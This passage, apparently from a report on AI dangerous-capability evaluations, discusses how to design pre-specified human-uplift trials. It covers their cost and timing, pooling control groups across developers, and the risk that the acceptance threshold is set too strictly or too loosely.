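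A test plan fixed in advance can still leave testers free to experiment, which they need because they often have to try many approaches before a model performs at its best. METR's 2024 protocol describes a good way to do this. Testers improve their methods on one set of tasks for as long as they like, then run the model on a separate set that they have not used for practice. The plan has to fix only the second stage.

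### Time, money and wrong numbers

The illustrative trial has three groups and 753 participants. If each participant works 16 hours at $50 an hour, pay comes to about $600,000, before the cost of laboratories, staff and graders. A limit of five points would need about 3,000 people and $2.4 million in pay. METR aimed to keep each evaluation under $2 million. It noted that ten a year would cost $20 million, and much more than this might start to be a significant expense for the smallest leading developers. Amazon used dozens of experts and had each plan graded four to six times, and Gupta and colleagues name this expense as an obstacle to repeating the study.

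Time is probably the harder constraint. METR thought a month was a reasonable delay, but recruiting, training and supervising 753 novices could easily take longer. A developer may release its next model within three months, so the results may be out of date when they arrive, as they were in the large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

Developers could reduce both costs by running one trial together, much as RECOVERY compared several Covid-19 treatments with a single group on usual care. Four developers with separate trials would need about 3,000 people. If they shared one internet-only group and one group with the expert's guide, they would need six groups and about 1,500 people. However, they would have to test at the same time, so each would depend on the others' schedules.

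The limit itself may also be wrong. Nobody knows whether ten extra novices in every hundred completing a harmless task would mean a large increase in the risk of an attack or almost none. METR expected most of the uncertainty in its protocol to concern whether the limit was in the right place, so it saw little value in raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%. Likewise, quadrupling the size of the trial to enforce a five-point limit would be a poor use of money without some reason to think that five is better than ten.

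A limit that is too strict delays a useful model or forces the developer to add filters that block harmless requests. The illustrative plan would do this fairly often, since even a model that gives no help would fail the trial one time in five. A limit that is too loose exposes the public to a danger that the developer has certified as acceptable. The expiry date restricts how long either mistake can last, but only if the developer has to justify the new limit before it tests the next model.
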